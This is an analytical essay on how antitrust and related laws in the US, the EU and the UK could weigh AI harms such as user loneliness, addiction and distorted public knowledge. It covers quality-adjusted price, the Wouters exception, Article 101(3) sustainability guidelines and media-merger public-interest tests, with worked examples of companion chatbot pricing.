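In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about competing AI firms that agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). It asked whether the law should treat such agreements as ordinary cooperation or give them special protection. The first of two suggested answers was that existing principles can separate genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation from naked restraints. The second was that such agreements are legally risky whatever the motive, so an exemption or official guidance would help.

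The U.S. Chamber of Commerce represents companies that antitrust plaintiffs sue, so it has an interest in how far the law reaches. Its panel is more varied. The Chamber's *The Prompt* (2025) lists 29 members, most of whom are former Justice Department or FTC officials who served in administrations of both parties, including Phillips and Wilson, the two dissenters of 2021. Members can skip questions, and the Chamber publishes their answers without names, so readers cannot tell whether a respondent advises an AI developer or a rival of one.

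Respondents opposed an exemption in most of the seven answers the Chamber quotes, and welcomed guidance in several. One warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

Another respondent objected to the first suggested answer because it seemed to accept that competition would give way as far as safety required. The respondent wrote that this would invite agencies and perhaps courts to "offset competitive harm with non-competition benefits". The respondent thought that *Professional Engineers* "arguably" precluded such balancing, that the agencies lacked the remit and expertise for it, and that allowing it could lead to weighing many other social and economic objectives against competition.

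"Arguably" is too weak for lawsuits under section 1, because the Court plainly refused to do this balancing. The word fits the agencies better, since an agency that thinks a safety agreement is worthwhile can decide not to sue, although a state or a group of subscribers could still sue.

The same respondent preferred agency guidance to an exemption because Congress might act on short-term politics and write rules that new technology would soon make obsolete. A colleague also doubted that Congress would produce anything coherent. These doubts are a problem for the view that legislatures should decide when safety matters more than competition. If courts may not weigh the two and Congress cannot be trusted to, the question goes unanswered. Another respondent's answer was to regulate AI before harm occurs, because the major developers had shown that they had no incentive to keep it safe.

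### Which arguments carry over to AI harm assessment

The argument about legislatures mostly does not apply outside antitrust. Stevens told the engineers to take their case to the legislature, and the separation of powers does not stop a legislature writing an AI statute from counting distress or public confusion. However, MacLeod points out that in 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the National Industrial Recovery Act, which had authorised industry codes of "fair competition", as an unconstitutional delegation of power. Congress might therefore need to give an AI regulator clearer instructions than to prevent social harm. This constraint does not apply to a developer deciding alone whether to release its own model.

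The argument about expertise is also much weaker when applied to regulators. Melamed himself contrasted antitrust judges with regulators who know one industry well, and he described regulation as an appropriate way to pursue non-economic objectives. A regulator that employs psychologists should be better than a trial judge at assessing evidence of dependence. Like the judge, it would have no common unit for comparing loneliness with price, but a legislature could make that comparison unnecessary by banning a feature for children.

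Unpredictability remains a serious worry. A developer about to spend a year on a product needs to know what an assessor will accept, and a requirement that the product's social effects be "acceptable" would not help much. Melamed doubted that detailed rules would solve this problem in antitrust, because they would be complex, go out of date and attract industry influence. Rules for AI would go out of date even faster because the technology changes so quickly. But part of the complexity he feared came from having to write rules for nearly every industry at once. If a statute required companion chatbots to log out users under 16 after an hour, developers would know what to do, even though the rule's purpose was not economic. Firms' ability to predict a result depends more on how precise the rule is than on whether the harm has a price.

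Developers could also still use non-market effects as a pretext. Large developers could support expensive wellbeing tests because smaller rivals cannot afford them, and Ginsburg warned that complex regulation is a barrier to new firms. A developer could also exaggerate an unpriced benefit, such as comfort for lonely users, to keep a harmful product on sale. An assessor can guard against both by asking who gains and requiring independent evidence. Excluding every non-market effect would also prevent the abuse, but it would leave out genuine harms and benefits.

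### Harms with no other forum

The main objection to the narrow test is that other laws may not cover the harms it excludes. Defenders of the test reply that any such gap should be filled by a new law rather than a looser test.

In antitrust, there is a good case for keeping the test narrow. Melamed noted that courts enforce antitrust law case by case, so it cannot deal systematically with a widespread social problem. Even a very broad rule of reason would not reach a company that designed an addictive product on its own. Judges who broadened the test would make it less predictable and help few of the people they meant to protect.

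The reply depends on legislatures acting. Ginsburg called corporate political influence a legitimate concern, and companies that profit from a harmful product can use that influence to block a bill. Some harms may therefore go unaddressed for years, though delay in Congress is not a good reason for judges to improvise.

The defenders' reply counts against using a narrow test in AI harm assessments. They recommend a new law for the harms that antitrust leaves out, and a statute requiring these assessments would be that law. If its drafters copied antitrust's limit to economic effects, the statute would leave open the gap it was supposed to close.

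## The case for counting wellbeing harm as a loss of product quality

Antitrust law protects customers from worse products as well as higher prices, and a chatbot that leaves its users lonelier or more anxious is arguably a worse product. Courts might therefore be able to count much wellbeing harm as lower quality, less choice or a hidden burden on users, all of which they can already consider under a rule of reason limited to economic effects. They would not need to wait for a new law or add social aims to the test.

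### Quality-adjusted price

This approach relies on quality-adjusted price, which is a product's price adjusted for the money value buyers put on its qualities. Suppose a manufacturer still sells a phone for $600 but fits a cheaper battery, and buyers would have paid $50 to keep the old one. The quality-adjusted price has gone up by $50, and buyers are as badly off as if the manufacturer had kept the old battery and charged $650.

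*Addictive Technology and Its Implications for Antitrust Enforcement* (2022), by the psychiatrist Rosenquist, the economist Scott Morton and the law professor Weinstein, applies this reasoning to social media. It argues that a platform that harms its users provides a lower-quality service, even if the users cannot see the difference. If anticompetitive conduct causes the decline, the quality-adjusted price has risen, which the paper calls "a traditional antitrust harm".

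This view has some official support. In 2018 a federal court in California accepted that phone buyers could show harm from the chip company Qualcomm's conduct if manufacturers would otherwise have made better phones at the same price, but a higher court later vacated the decision on procedural grounds. The federal agencies' 2010 merger guidelines listed lower quality, less variety, poorer service and less innovation among the harms of market power. In practice, though, the agencies have often argued mainly about prices and output, according to Rosenquist and colleagues.

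The Supreme Court has also recognised that buyers can overlook part of what a product will cost them. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the plaintiffs accused Kodak of using its monopoly over spare parts for its copiers to control repairs. Kodak replied that it could not overcharge for parts and repairs, because buyers would compare the lifetime cost of each copier and choose another brand. The Court doubted this, since much of the necessary information was difficult or impossible to get at the time of purchase. Rosenquist and colleagues think a typical social media user is much less able to work out the full effects of using a platform than a business is to work out the full cost of a copier. But the Court was deciding whether Kodak might have market power, not whether a hidden cost is an antitrust harm in itself, so the case supports only part of their argument.

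### When the product is free

Many chatbots and most social media platforms charge users nothing, but users give up data and attention in exchange. Suppose a free assistant shows advertisements that cause the average user $2 worth of lost time and irritation a month. Its developer buys the only close rival and then shows twice as many. The price is still zero, but the quality-adjusted price has risen from $2 to $4, and a challenger could present this increase as harm from the merger.

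Privacy can fit the same analysis. If the rival used to delete conversations after a month and the new owner keeps them forever, users have lost a feature that some chose the rival for. The challenger only has to show that customers wanted privacy and that the firms competed to provide it, not that privacy is a right or a social good.

Attention is harder to assess, because the time people spend on a product may be a burden to them or a sign that they like it. A court that sees usage rise after a merger could easily conclude that the product has improved.

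### Addictive products

Courts often treat higher output as a sign that consumers are better off. Consumer welfare is roughly the difference between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay for it, which is harder to measure than output. If people buy more and nothing else has changed, the price has probably fallen or the quality has improved, so they are probably better off. In *American Express*, the majority relied partly on the growth in card transactions. Rosenquist and colleagues objected that people had long been moving from cash to cards, and that nobody had linked the growth to the contract terms in dispute.

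Rosenquist and colleagues argued that output is an even worse guide to how much consumers benefit when a product is addictive. They adopted economists' definition of harmful addiction as compulsive use that does measurable harm and makes later compulsive use more likely. An addicted person may expect a product to do them more harm than good, want to stop, and use it anyway. The paper therefore distinguished a person's "long-run self", who would prefer not to become addicted, from the "short-run self", who wants to keep using the product. Rosenquist and colleagues thought antitrust should protect the long-run self. Otherwise, a company that sold the opioid painkiller OxyContin could claim that its addicted customers benefited from the extra pills they took.

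They chose painkillers as a comparison because a moderate amount can do a lot of good. They thought the same was true of social media, and it is probably true of companion chatbots too. A court therefore cannot assume that all use is harmful or that more use is better.

One proposal would change what a defendant has to prove. Once a challenger has shown harm to competition, a company that cites increased use in its defense would have to show that the increase made users better off. The company normally has to prove the benefits of its conduct anyway, and it has the usage data. It might show that its conduct attracted new users who stay for short periods. If the data instead showed teenagers staying on late at night, the increase would be weak evidence of a benefit.

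This argument would help challengers if a chatbot feature that people struggle to stop using had increased output. But Rosenquist and colleagues were writing about social media, and about mergers and monopolies rather than agreements under section 1. Courts use output in much the same way in section 1 cases, so a lawyer could make the same argument there, but that would extend the original proposal.

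### Would more competition make products safer?

Rosenquist and colleagues expected more competition to lead at least some firms to offer safer products. Volvo has long sold cars on its reputation for safety, and Apple advertises its privacy protections. Tobacco companies have developed less harmful products. TikTok added a tool for limiting screen time in 2019 and more parental controls in 2020, which Rosenquist and colleagues saw as competition over safety.

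The TikTok example is weak evidence. The company may have added the screen-time tool in response to political pressure, and the tool's existence does not show that people chose TikTok because of it or used the app less. Someone choosing a companion chatbot may also have nothing like the crash-test results that car buyers can compare.

Rosenquist and colleagues acknowledged that competition could instead cause a "race to the bottom", in which rivals make their products more addictive to sell more advertising. They thought this risk was worth taking because a dominant platform also has a reason to make its product addictive. A cigarette monopolist would probably raise prices, so people would smoke less. But a monopolist that funds a free service with advertising earns more when people use the service for longer, so its users may get a worse product and also spend more time on it.

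The developer of a chatbot with a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra when a subscriber stays for another hour. Rosenquist and colleagues favoured subscriptions partly for this reason. But the developer still benefits if a dependent subscriber never cancels. A monopolist might also raise the fee, which would drive some people away from a harmful product, as higher prices do with cigarettes. The case for more competition therefore depends partly on how the developer makes money.

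### A $20 chatbot and a $22 rival

Users may not choose a safer product even when one exists. Suppose two companion chatbots are equally enjoyable. One costs $20 a month and does $5 of harm to each user, of which users notice only $1. The other costs $22 and does no harm.

| | Price | Harm | Harm users notice | Apparent cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | $20 | $5 | $1 | $21 | $25 |
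| Harmless rival | $22 | $0 | $0 | $22 | $22 |

Users compare $21 with $22 and choose the first chatbot. That chatbot's true cost is $25, so each user loses $3 a month by not choosing the rival. The rival could win them over by charging less than $21, unless it needs $22 to cover its costs.

The first developer has little reason to fix its product. Suppose it could remove the harm for $2 per user and raise its price to $22. Its users would be $3 better off, but the chatbot would seem to cost them $22 instead of $21, and some would leave for any competitor that still caused the harm and charged $20. In general, a developer profits from removing a harm only if the fix costs less than the part of the harm that users notice. Rosenquist and colleagues made the same point when they wrote that platforms compete on perceived quality because users cannot measure true quality.

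Price competition can even make some people worse off. Suppose new firms copy the harmful chatbot and the price falls to $15. Someone who values the chatbot at $18 a month would not have bought it at an apparent cost of $21, but now buys it at an apparent cost of $16. The true cost is $20, so this person loses $2 a month. A user who values it at $30 gains $5 a month from the price cut. A court that looked only at prices and output would conclude that the market was working well.

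Better information could solve the problem. If users noticed more than $2 of the harm, the harmful chatbot would seem more expensive than its rival and they would switch. An independent rating could inform them, and Rosenquist and colleagues hoped that safer firms would advertise such ratings. A $4 tax on the harmful chatbot, equal to the harm that users miss, would also make them switch, but a court hearing an antitrust case cannot impose one.

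Suppose the first developer buys the harmless rival and shuts it down. Since everyone had already chosen the harmful chatbot, nobody is worse off that month, but users have lost the chance to switch once they learn about the harm. Rosenquist and colleagues propose that an agency could establish its case by showing that the rival was an innovator that competed on quality, or might do so later, and they count protecting mental health as a form of quality. If the test ignored future choices, anyone challenging the purchase would find it hardest to prove harm when users knew least about it.

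An agreement to withhold information from users would be easier to challenge. If the two developers agreed not to publish the results of wellbeing tests that customers wanted to see, the case would resemble the one about dentists who withheld X-rays from insurers, and the challenger would not have to assign a monetary value to loneliness.

### *United States v. Brown University*

Defendants can also appeal to quality and choice, which can make a social aim look like an economic one. The best-known example is *U.S. v. Brown University in Providence in State of R.I.* (1993), a decision about student aid by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court.

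In 1958 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the eight Ivy League universities formed the Ivy Overlap Group. They agreed to award aid only for financial need, not for merit. They also met each April to agree on how much a family should pay if its child was admitted to more than one of the schools. Their common formula was less generous than the federal one in several respects. For example, it included contributions from both parents if they were divorced, while the federal formula included only the contribution of the parent with custody.

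The government regarded this as price fixing. The Ivy League universities settled in 1991, but MIT went to trial. MIT admitted students without considering whether they could pay, and then met their full financial need. In the 1991–92 academic year, 57 per cent of its entering class received aid. It could have filled every place with students who paid in full.

MIT (1992) argued in its post-trial brief that the arrangement improved quality. It acknowledged that some students might be harmed but said they could still choose where to study. It argued separately that non-economic justifications were relevant. The trial judge ruled against MIT after a shortened analysis. The Third Circuit reversed the judgment and ordered a full rule-of-reason inquiry because the judge had not adequately considered MIT's economic and social justifications.

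The appeals court described two of the claimed benefits in familiar antitrust terms. As Rooney and Fleming (2019) recount in *Assessing Qualitative Justifications Under Taft's Rule of Reason*, the court said that the agreement may have improved the education the universities offered, and that it gave consumers more choice by making that education available to more students. The court also wrote that a restraint "cannot be justified solely on the basis of social welfare concerns". Helping poorer students was therefore not a sufficient defence, but it could support one if it also widened choice or improved the product.

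The distinction is hard to reconcile with the engineers' case. According to the universities' manual, the agreement was meant to let students choose among them "for non-financial reasons". Like the engineers, the universities had agreed to stop buyers from comparing prices and said that buyers would benefit. They could also argue that they were extending a service to people who otherwise could not afford it. Austin (2006), in *Ivy League Price-Fixing*, called this distinction "razor thin" and thought the agreement had been designed to replace market choices. An outstanding student whose family could afford the fees might have paid less if the universities had been free to compete with merit scholarships.

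Judge Weis, one of the three appeal judges in *United States v. Brown University*, wrote that the Sherman Act did not cover student aid because it was charity rather than trade. He compared the universities to two philanthropists who agree that one will help the homeless on the east side of town and the other those on the west. On his view, MIT did not need to present its social aim as an economic one.

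No court decided whether the agreement had widened choice or improved education. MIT settled in 1993, and Congress passed an exemption that let universities agree to give aid only on the basis of need. The decision is therefore a precedent for hearing this kind of argument, but it doesn't show that the argument was true.

Rooney and Fleming also pointed out that many of the social benefits in the case seemed to go to the general public instead of to students in the market, and that the court did not explain how to weigh them against higher prices. They wanted judges to give more weight to benefits that are hard to quantify, but found that later courts had mostly not done so. In 2015, another federal appeals court refused to uphold a hospital merger merely because it might help the hospital serve patients better. The court required the merging parties to show that this benefit undermined the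 prediction that the merger would harm competition, including by raising prices. In the litigation that led to *Alston*, the NCAA claimed that its pay rules improved the experience of college. The trial judge rejected that claim before trial because the NCAA's expert had not studied whether the rules did so.

AI developers who agreed to remove a harmful feature would probably meet similar resistance. They could argue that the agreement lowered the quality-adjusted price, just as removing the harm for $2 lowers it from $25 to $22 in the chatbot example. But if they defended the agreement by saying that customers would otherwise choose the wrong product, they would be repeating the engineers' argument. An agreement to disclose the harm in a standard form would be easier to defend, because it would help users compare products.

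### Which harms count as lost quality

Treating harm as lost quality works only for harm to customers. Rosenquist and colleagues deliberately left harms to other people and to democracy out of their study. If a companion chatbot makes a user lonely, that may be a defect in the product, but this approach doesn't count the loss to friends who never bought or used it. Similarly, it counts slanted answers about drinking water as a defect for users who wanted accurate ones, but leaves out any harm to a neighbour who never used the assistant.

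The loss must also result from reduced competition. If ten developers compete fiercely and all ten sell chatbots that make people lonelier, there is no merger, agreement or exclusionary conduct to challenge. In the $20 example, users lose $3 a month even though neither developer does anything that antitrust law forbids.

Finally, the harm should be one that customers would object to if they understood it. If a man cancels his subscription after learning that his chatbot is making him lonelier, the product was worse than he had realized. If he understands the effect and still prefers the chatbot to his friends, it is harder to say that he received a worse product than he wanted. Rosenquist and colleagues would ask whether that choice fits his long-run preferences, which makes sense if he has repeatedly tried to stop and failed. If he has never wanted to stop, a judge who called the chatbot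 defective would be overriding his choice.

The approach may be more useful outside antitrust, where an assessor can count economic effects without having to find a loss of competition. The regulator in the earlier example calculated that a companion chatbot had a net benefit of $30 million a year, but left out users who became lonelier without paying for therapy or missing work. If the regulator used quality-adjusted prices, it would estimate what those users would have paid to avoid the loneliness. If that amount was $35 million a year, the net benefit would become a net loss of $5 million. The regulator could reach this result while still considering only economic effects, if it had a credible way to estimate the $35 million.

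## The case for widening the test to social effects

A competition test that treats harm to wellbeing as a loss of product quality leaves out everyone who is not a customer. It could cover their losses if it explicitly weighed social aims alongside economic ones. Some American critics of antitrust's economic focus want to move toward such a test, and European and British law already allow social aims to be considered in certain cases.

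### The American critics

Critics mainly target the consumer welfare standard, partly on historical grounds. Steinbaum and Stucke, in the University of Chicago's law review, described the primary aim of the antitrust laws as dispersing significant private power wherever it arises in the economy, including in supply chains and the labour market. On this view, judges narrowed the law when they made consumer welfare its goal. Ginsburg, who defends the standard, called its acceptance as antitrust's sole purpose "a hard-won victory", which suggests that lawyers once took other purposes seriously, whether or not they were right to do so.

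The critics also argue that a powerful company affects people as citizens, not only as customers. Steinbaum and Stucke warned that a few corporations could treat Americans with "beneficence or spite" as they chose. *Why consumer welfare standard should remain bedrock antitrust policy* (2018), a defense of the consumer welfare standard by the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, lists values that critics think the standard neglects, including privacy, workers' interests, small businesses and healthy democratic processes.

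Suppose two free AI assistants each answer 40 per cent of a country's questions, and their developers want to merge. The merged assistant would stay free and work as well as before. A critic could still object that any slant in its answers would now affect 80 per cent of the country's questions, with few competing answers to expose it.

Yet many of the critics do not ask judges to weigh democracy against prices. Wu (2018), in *After Consumer Welfare, Now What?*, proposed that courts ask whether conduct is part of the competitive process or is meant to "suppress or even destroy competition". Courts would no longer have to consider consumer welfare in every case. Wu's question is still about competition, so a judge could ask it without departing from *Professional Engineers*. Developers who agreed among themselves to remove an addictive feature would probably still lose, and a developer who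 shipped one in a fiercely competitive market would face no antitrust liability. Melamed and Petit (2018), in *Before "After Consumer Welfare"*, replied that Wu had misunderstood how antitrust law works under the existing standard.

Pasquale would go further by supplementing economics with political science on power, history and sociology on race and social dynamics, and philosophy on values. These fields would add evidence about dependence and public debate that an economist might miss. But judges would still need a way to decide when the disciplines disagree, so Melamed's objection about unlike values would still apply.

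### Wouters and Meca-Medina

European courts sometimes excuse a restraint on competition because it serves a social aim. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) prohibits agreements that have "as their object or effect" the restriction of competition, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has made an exception for some rules that serve the public interest.

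The Netherlands Bar had forbidden its members, on ethical grounds, to form partnerships with accountants. In *Wouters* (2002), the CJEU accepted that this could distort competition, but it upheld the rule because the restriction was inherent in pursuing a legitimate objective and went no further than necessary. Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court of Justice Delineates the Scope of the Wouters Exception* recounts how the CJEU then applied the same reasoning to the Olympic anti-doping rules in *Meca-Medina* (2006). The Dutch lawyers had defended a restraint by pointing to their profession's duties to the public, much as the American engineers had, but the European judges, unlike the American ones, were willing to consider the argument.

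The CJEU's *ROGON GmbH & Co. KG v Deutscher Fußball-Bund eV* (2026) sets out the current conditions. The restraint must pursue a legitimate public-interest objective that is not itself anticompetitive, the means must be genuinely necessary, and any resulting restriction of competition must not go beyond what is necessary. None of these conditions requires customers to benefit, so gains to the wider public can count in full.

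The main limit on the *Wouters* exception comes from *European Superleague Company* (2023). FIFA and UEFA, football's world and European governing bodies, required their approval for any new competition between clubs, and twelve leading clubs wanted to start one. The CJEU ruled against the approval rules and held that the exception is not available for a "restriction by object", meaning conduct so harmful to competition by its nature that a court need not examine its effects. A month later, the CJEU took the same approach to minimum fees for lawyers in Bulgaria. *Goldfarb*, the American case about lawyers' minimum fees, might therefore have come out the same way in Europe. The engineers' case might have too, if a European court had treated a ban on competitive bidding as a restriction by object.

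Lawyers dispute whether this limit was new. Pablo Ibáñez Colomo argued in Chillin'Competition's *Legitimate aims and restrictions by object (I)* (2024) that it merely made the earlier law explicit. He reasoned that if a restraint is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim, that aim is its object, so its object is not anticompetitive. A lawyer who had represented complainants in a related speed-skating case argued in the Wolters Kluwer article that the CJEU had changed the law while pretending otherwise. Judges must now classify the restraint before they may consider its purpose, and the lawyer wondered whether the exception had become practically obsolete.

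The exception still applies, at least in sport. In *ROGON*, agents challenged German football rules that required them to register, made clubs and players disclose what they paid agents, and banned commissions on the transfer of minors. The CJEU's press release *The regulations of the German Football Association* (2026) says the exception can cover such rules even though the agents do not belong to the association. The German courts must decide whether the rules meet the conditions. Less than a week later, the CJEU applied the exception to FIFA's worldwide rules on agents, according to Macfarlanes' *ROGON, RRC Sports and the football ecosystem*. PYMNTS reported that the court also considered an agreement between football clubs not to sign one another's players during the pandemic, and refused to treat every such agreement as a restriction by object.

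An association of AI developers might try to use the exception to defend two rules. One would forbid companion chatbots to plead with users who want to log off, to protect those users' wellbeing. The other would forbid developers to sell favourable mentions in answers about health or elections, to protect public epistemics. Both aims are plausibly in the public interest, and the association could cite benefits to users' friends and to voters who never use an assistant.

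Applying the exception to rules adopted by a trade association for software companies would face two difficulties. In *European Superleague Company* the CJEU described the exception as covering rules adopted by bodies "such as a professional association or a sporting association", and a software trade association may not be similar enough. The CJEU's press release on *ROGON* also stresses that clubs, players and agents have to cooperate to some extent to produce attractive matches. A chatbot developer, by contrast, can sell its product without help from rivals.

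### Article 101(3) and the three kinds of benefit

Article 101(3) gives parties to an agreement that restricts competition a second defence if the agreement meets four conditions. It must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only indispensable restrictions, and leave enough competition in place.

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, explained in 2023 guidelines how it applies these conditions to "sustainability agreements". Conventus Law notes that the term covers human rights and living incomes as well as the environment. The Commission also gives a health example, in which food manufacturers with 70 per cent of sales agree on recommended fat levels. It thinks the agreement would probably be lawful, partly because consumers would gain information and better health.

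The Commission first asks whether an agreement restricts competition. An industry standard usually passes this step if it was developed openly and transparently, outsiders can ignore it or adopt it later, members can exceed it, and members share no more sensitive information than they need to. Also, either the standard must not significantly raise prices or lower quality, or its members must have no more than 20 per cent of any market it affects. Many modest standards for chatbots could probably meet these conditions without anyone having to measure loneliness.

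If the agreement does restrict competition, the parties must show that it has objective, concrete and verifiable benefits, and that they could not have achieved them in a less restrictive way. The Commission allows them to argue that the agreement is indispensable because consumers know too little to weigh its benefits to them against its costs, and so overrate the immediate costs. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument from the engineers.

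The next step is to add up the benefits to consumers. The Commission distinguishes three kinds:

- *Individual use benefits* come from using the product. Vegetables grown with organic fertiliser may taste better or be healthier.
- *Individual non-use benefits* come from caring about other people. Someone may pay more for a washing liquid because it pollutes less, even though it cleans no better. The parties can use surveys to find out how much more consumers would pay, but they have to allow for the gap between what people tell a survey and what they buy.
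- *Collective benefits* reach a wider part of society whether or not individual buyers value them. Drivers who are unwilling to pay for cleaner fuel still breathe cleaner air if every seller switches to it.

Collective benefits count only so far as they reach the consumers who bear the cost. Drivers breathe the same air as the people around them, so cleaner air can count in favour of a fuel agreement. Most European buyers of cotton clothing do not live where the cotton grows, so less pollution there does not count unless they are willing to pay for it.

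The fair-share condition requires that the consumers in the market, as a group, end up no worse off. Without it, companies could charge the buyers of one product for a benefit to everyone else. This would amount to a private tax, and unlike a parliament that taxes polluting products, the companies would not have to face the voters who pay. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2022) argued that competition law must protect consumers from bearing a disproportionate share of the cost of becoming sustainable.

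The Commission illustrates the whole analysis with a washing machine example that resembles the 1999 decision Ginsburg criticised. All the manufacturers agree to stop selling their least efficient models, which make up 35 per cent of sales. People who would have bought one pay at least €40 to €70 more. Advertising had failed to persuade them to buy efficient models, because many found it hard to weigh future bills against the purchase price. The average buyer recovers the extra cost within one or two years through lower electricity and water bills, and the machines last at least five years. Buyers also share in the environmental benefit. The Commission concludes that the agreement would probably be lawful.

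The $20 chatbot from the earlier example fits this analysis well. If only one developer removed the harm, it would lose customers, because users notice so little of the harm. If all developers agreed to remove it and each raised its price by $2 to cover the cost, users would be $3 a month better off, which is an individual use benefit. The developers would have to show that a warning label would not work as well. They would not be allowed to agree on the $2 increase, because the Commission treats agreements to pass costs on to customers as restrictions by object.

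A harm to public epistemics is harder to fit into the test. Suppose developers agree to check their assistants' answers about public health more thoroughly, which costs each of 10 million subscribers $1 a month. The checks improve public debate by an amount worth $30 million a month, or 50 cents for each of 60 million adults. Society gains three times what the checks cost, but subscribers pay $10 million and get back only $5 million, so the agreement fails the test.

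The developers could count other benefits. If each subscriber also valued more accurate answers to their own questions at 60 cents, they would get $1.10 for their dollar and the agreement could pass. A subscriber's willingness to pay for an assistant that does not mislead other people would count too. But nobody has a figure like the $30 million. The Commission admits there is little experience of quantifying collective benefits and accepts other evidence if it shows a clear and more than marginal benefit to consumers in the market. It also warns that benefits spread over a large part of society are less likely to overlap substantially with a product's consumers, and gains in public knowledge are usually spread that way.

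Article 101(3), as the Commission applies it, therefore widens the test less than it appears to. Simmons & Simmons' *Sustainability in the Commission's Revised Horizontal Guidelines* calls the allowance for collective benefits a "narrow window". Bellis (2023) complained that the Commission is suspicious of agreements that may raise prices. *A fair share of sustainability benefits for consumers* (2024) describes the guidelines as portraying sustainability as an economic benefit rather than a moral one. That approach is close to the proposal to treat wellbeing as product quality, but it also counts buyers' concern for other people and buyers' own share of a public benefit.

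### The UK's test for media mergers

Both European routes are defences for companies that have restricted competition. In the UK, a social harm can justify stopping a deal that competition authorities don't object to.

The Enterprise Act 2002 lets the Secretary of State intervene in a media merger on specified public-interest grounds. A letter from the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) to a German publisher, *Proposed acquisition of the Telegraph Media Group Holdings Limited by Axel Springer* (2026), lists four that may apply to newspapers: accurate presentation of news, free expression of opinion, a sufficient plurality of views, and a sufficient plurality of people in control of the media that serve each audience. After an intervention, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reports on competition and Ofcom, the communications regulator, reports on the media grounds. They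 divided the work this way when RedBird IMI, an investment group backed from Abu Dhabi, tried to buy the *Telegraph*, and DCMS (2024) asked Ofcom to consider accuracy and free expression.

In December 2016 the American company 21st Century Fox, which already owned about 39 per cent of the broadcaster Sky, announced a bid for the rest. The European Commission, which then had sole authority to assess the deal's effect on competition, approved it without conditions in five weeks. The Commission's *Mergers* (2017) described assessments of competition and media plurality as "very different" and left the media plurality assessment to the UK.

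The minister had already intervened on two grounds, the plurality of people in control of the media and a genuine commitment to broadcasting standards. Ofcom found that the merged company would have the third largest reach of any news provider, after the BBC and ITN, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The CMA then held a longer inquiry. Matt Hancock, by then the minister responsible, told Parliament in June 2018 (*Media Mergers*) that the CMA feared Sky News would lose editorial independence and the Murdoch family's trust, which had large stakes in Fox and in newspapers, would gain influence over public opinion and the political agenda. Hancock agreed that the deal could be expected to harm plurality, but did not conclude that Fox lacked commitment to broadcasting standards.

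The CMA considered several remedies, including a firewall between Sky News and the Murdochs and a ban on the deal. Hancock preferred a sale of Sky News to Disney or another suitable buyer, with at least ten years of guaranteed funding. In July 2018 his successor, Wright, confirmed in *Written Ministerial Statement* that the government had accepted undertakings to sell Sky News to Disney. The American cable company Comcast then outbid Fox for Sky, so the remedy never took effect.

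The authorities in this case relied on evidence about audiences and ownership, which is much easier to collect than evidence about what people believe. Nobody put a monetary value on public debate or proved that voters would know less. The DCMS's *Public Interest Decisions by the Secretary of State* (2018) records only that the merger "may be expected to operate against the public interest" on plurality grounds.

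An AI developer that tried to buy a national newspaper could face the same inquiry. Parliament could also extend the test to mergers between AI assistants, so that Ofcom would ask how much of the public's news came through each one. Even then, the test would apply only when ownership changed, so it would not cover a popular assistant that gave slanted answers about drinking water if its developer bought no other company. The media grounds also do not include users' wellbeing, so an authority reviewing a merger of two companion chatbots could not object on those grounds that the new owner planned to make both more addictive.

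### Unpredictability, politics and weak evidence

Wu answers the charge of unpredictability by arguing that asking about the competitive process is at least as predictable as applying the abstract idea of consumer welfare. That reply works for Wu's own proposal, which leaves social effects out of individual cases, but it is a weaker defense of the European exception. According to the Wolters Kluwer article, six rulings in the two decades before *European Superleague Company* had left considerable uncertainty about when the exception applied. In 2023, a German court asked the CJEU about the German football rules in *ROGON*, which took effect in 2015. The CJEU answered three years later, and the German court still has to decide whether the rules are lawful.

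A legislature can reduce the uncertainty by listing the social effects that count. In the Fox case, the minister could consider only the two grounds named at the start. The Commission's safe harbour and worked examples also help. But a short list is less flexible. The British list, for example, leaves out wellbeing.

Opponents also worry that a wider test could be used for political ends. In *Hipster Antitrust* (Competition Policy International, 2018), Elyse Dorsey, Jan Rybnicek and Joshua Wright linked the American critics' ideas to rent-seeking, the pursuit of profit through political favours. The danger seems greatest with the media, because a minister who decides who may own a newspaper has an interest in how it covers the government. British ministers describe their role as "quasi-judicial", including in a 2026 statement to Parliament about a bid for the *Telegraph* by the *Daily Mail*'s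 owner. Once they intervene, they must obtain reports from the CMA and Ofcom, and in the Fox case the government published the evidence and consulted on the remedy.

The decision whether to intervene gets less scrutiny. According to the letter to Axel Springer, which also wanted the *Telegraph*, the minister had examined "a range of evidence" and did not currently intend to intervene. The letter does not explain why. There may have been good reasons, since the *Mail*'s owner already controls a large share of British newspapers. If an AI test used similar powers, a duty to publish reasons for not intervening would make favouritism easier to detect.

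The third objection is that companies will claim social benefits they cannot prove. BEUC feared that looser rules would encourage "green- or ethical washing", with consumers paying more for little in return. The Commission responds by putting the burden of proof on the companies, which have to describe the benefit, identify who receives it and show that it outweighs the harm to consumers. It is hard to judge how well this works. Copenhagen Economics' *Clearing the air?* observes that there was no case law on such agreements to guide companies. The British approach requires less proof and carries a different risk. The Media Reform Coalition's *MRC statement on Fox/Sky merger decision* (2018) complained that the authorities had been too easily satisfied about Fox's commitment to broadcasting standards, despite harassment settlements and accusations of a cover-up against its controlling shareholder.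 A wider test allows an authority to consider a social harm, but the authority may still decide on the evidence that the harm is too small to matter.

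## The case for assessing AI harms without an economic test

The European and British tests apply to agreements and mergers, so they may not reach a developer that builds a harmful chatbot on its own. Some lawmakers have therefore written laws that address the harm directly. Some of these laws ban a practice outright, some give people rights that companies must respect, and some require a company to look for harms its own product may cause and reduce them. An assessor can act under any of these laws without first finding higher prices, lower output or weaker competition.

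### Whether such losses can have a price

One argument for this approach is moral. In 1785, Immanuel Kant distinguished between things that have a price, which something of equal value can replace, and things that have a dignity, which nothing can replace. The philosopher Joseph Raz applied a similar idea to friendship in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), arguing that only people who regard friendship as not comparable with money are capable of having friends. If Raz was right, an assessor who records a loss of $500 or $5,000 for the man who stopped seeing his friends after a year with a companion chatbot has misdescribed what happened to him.

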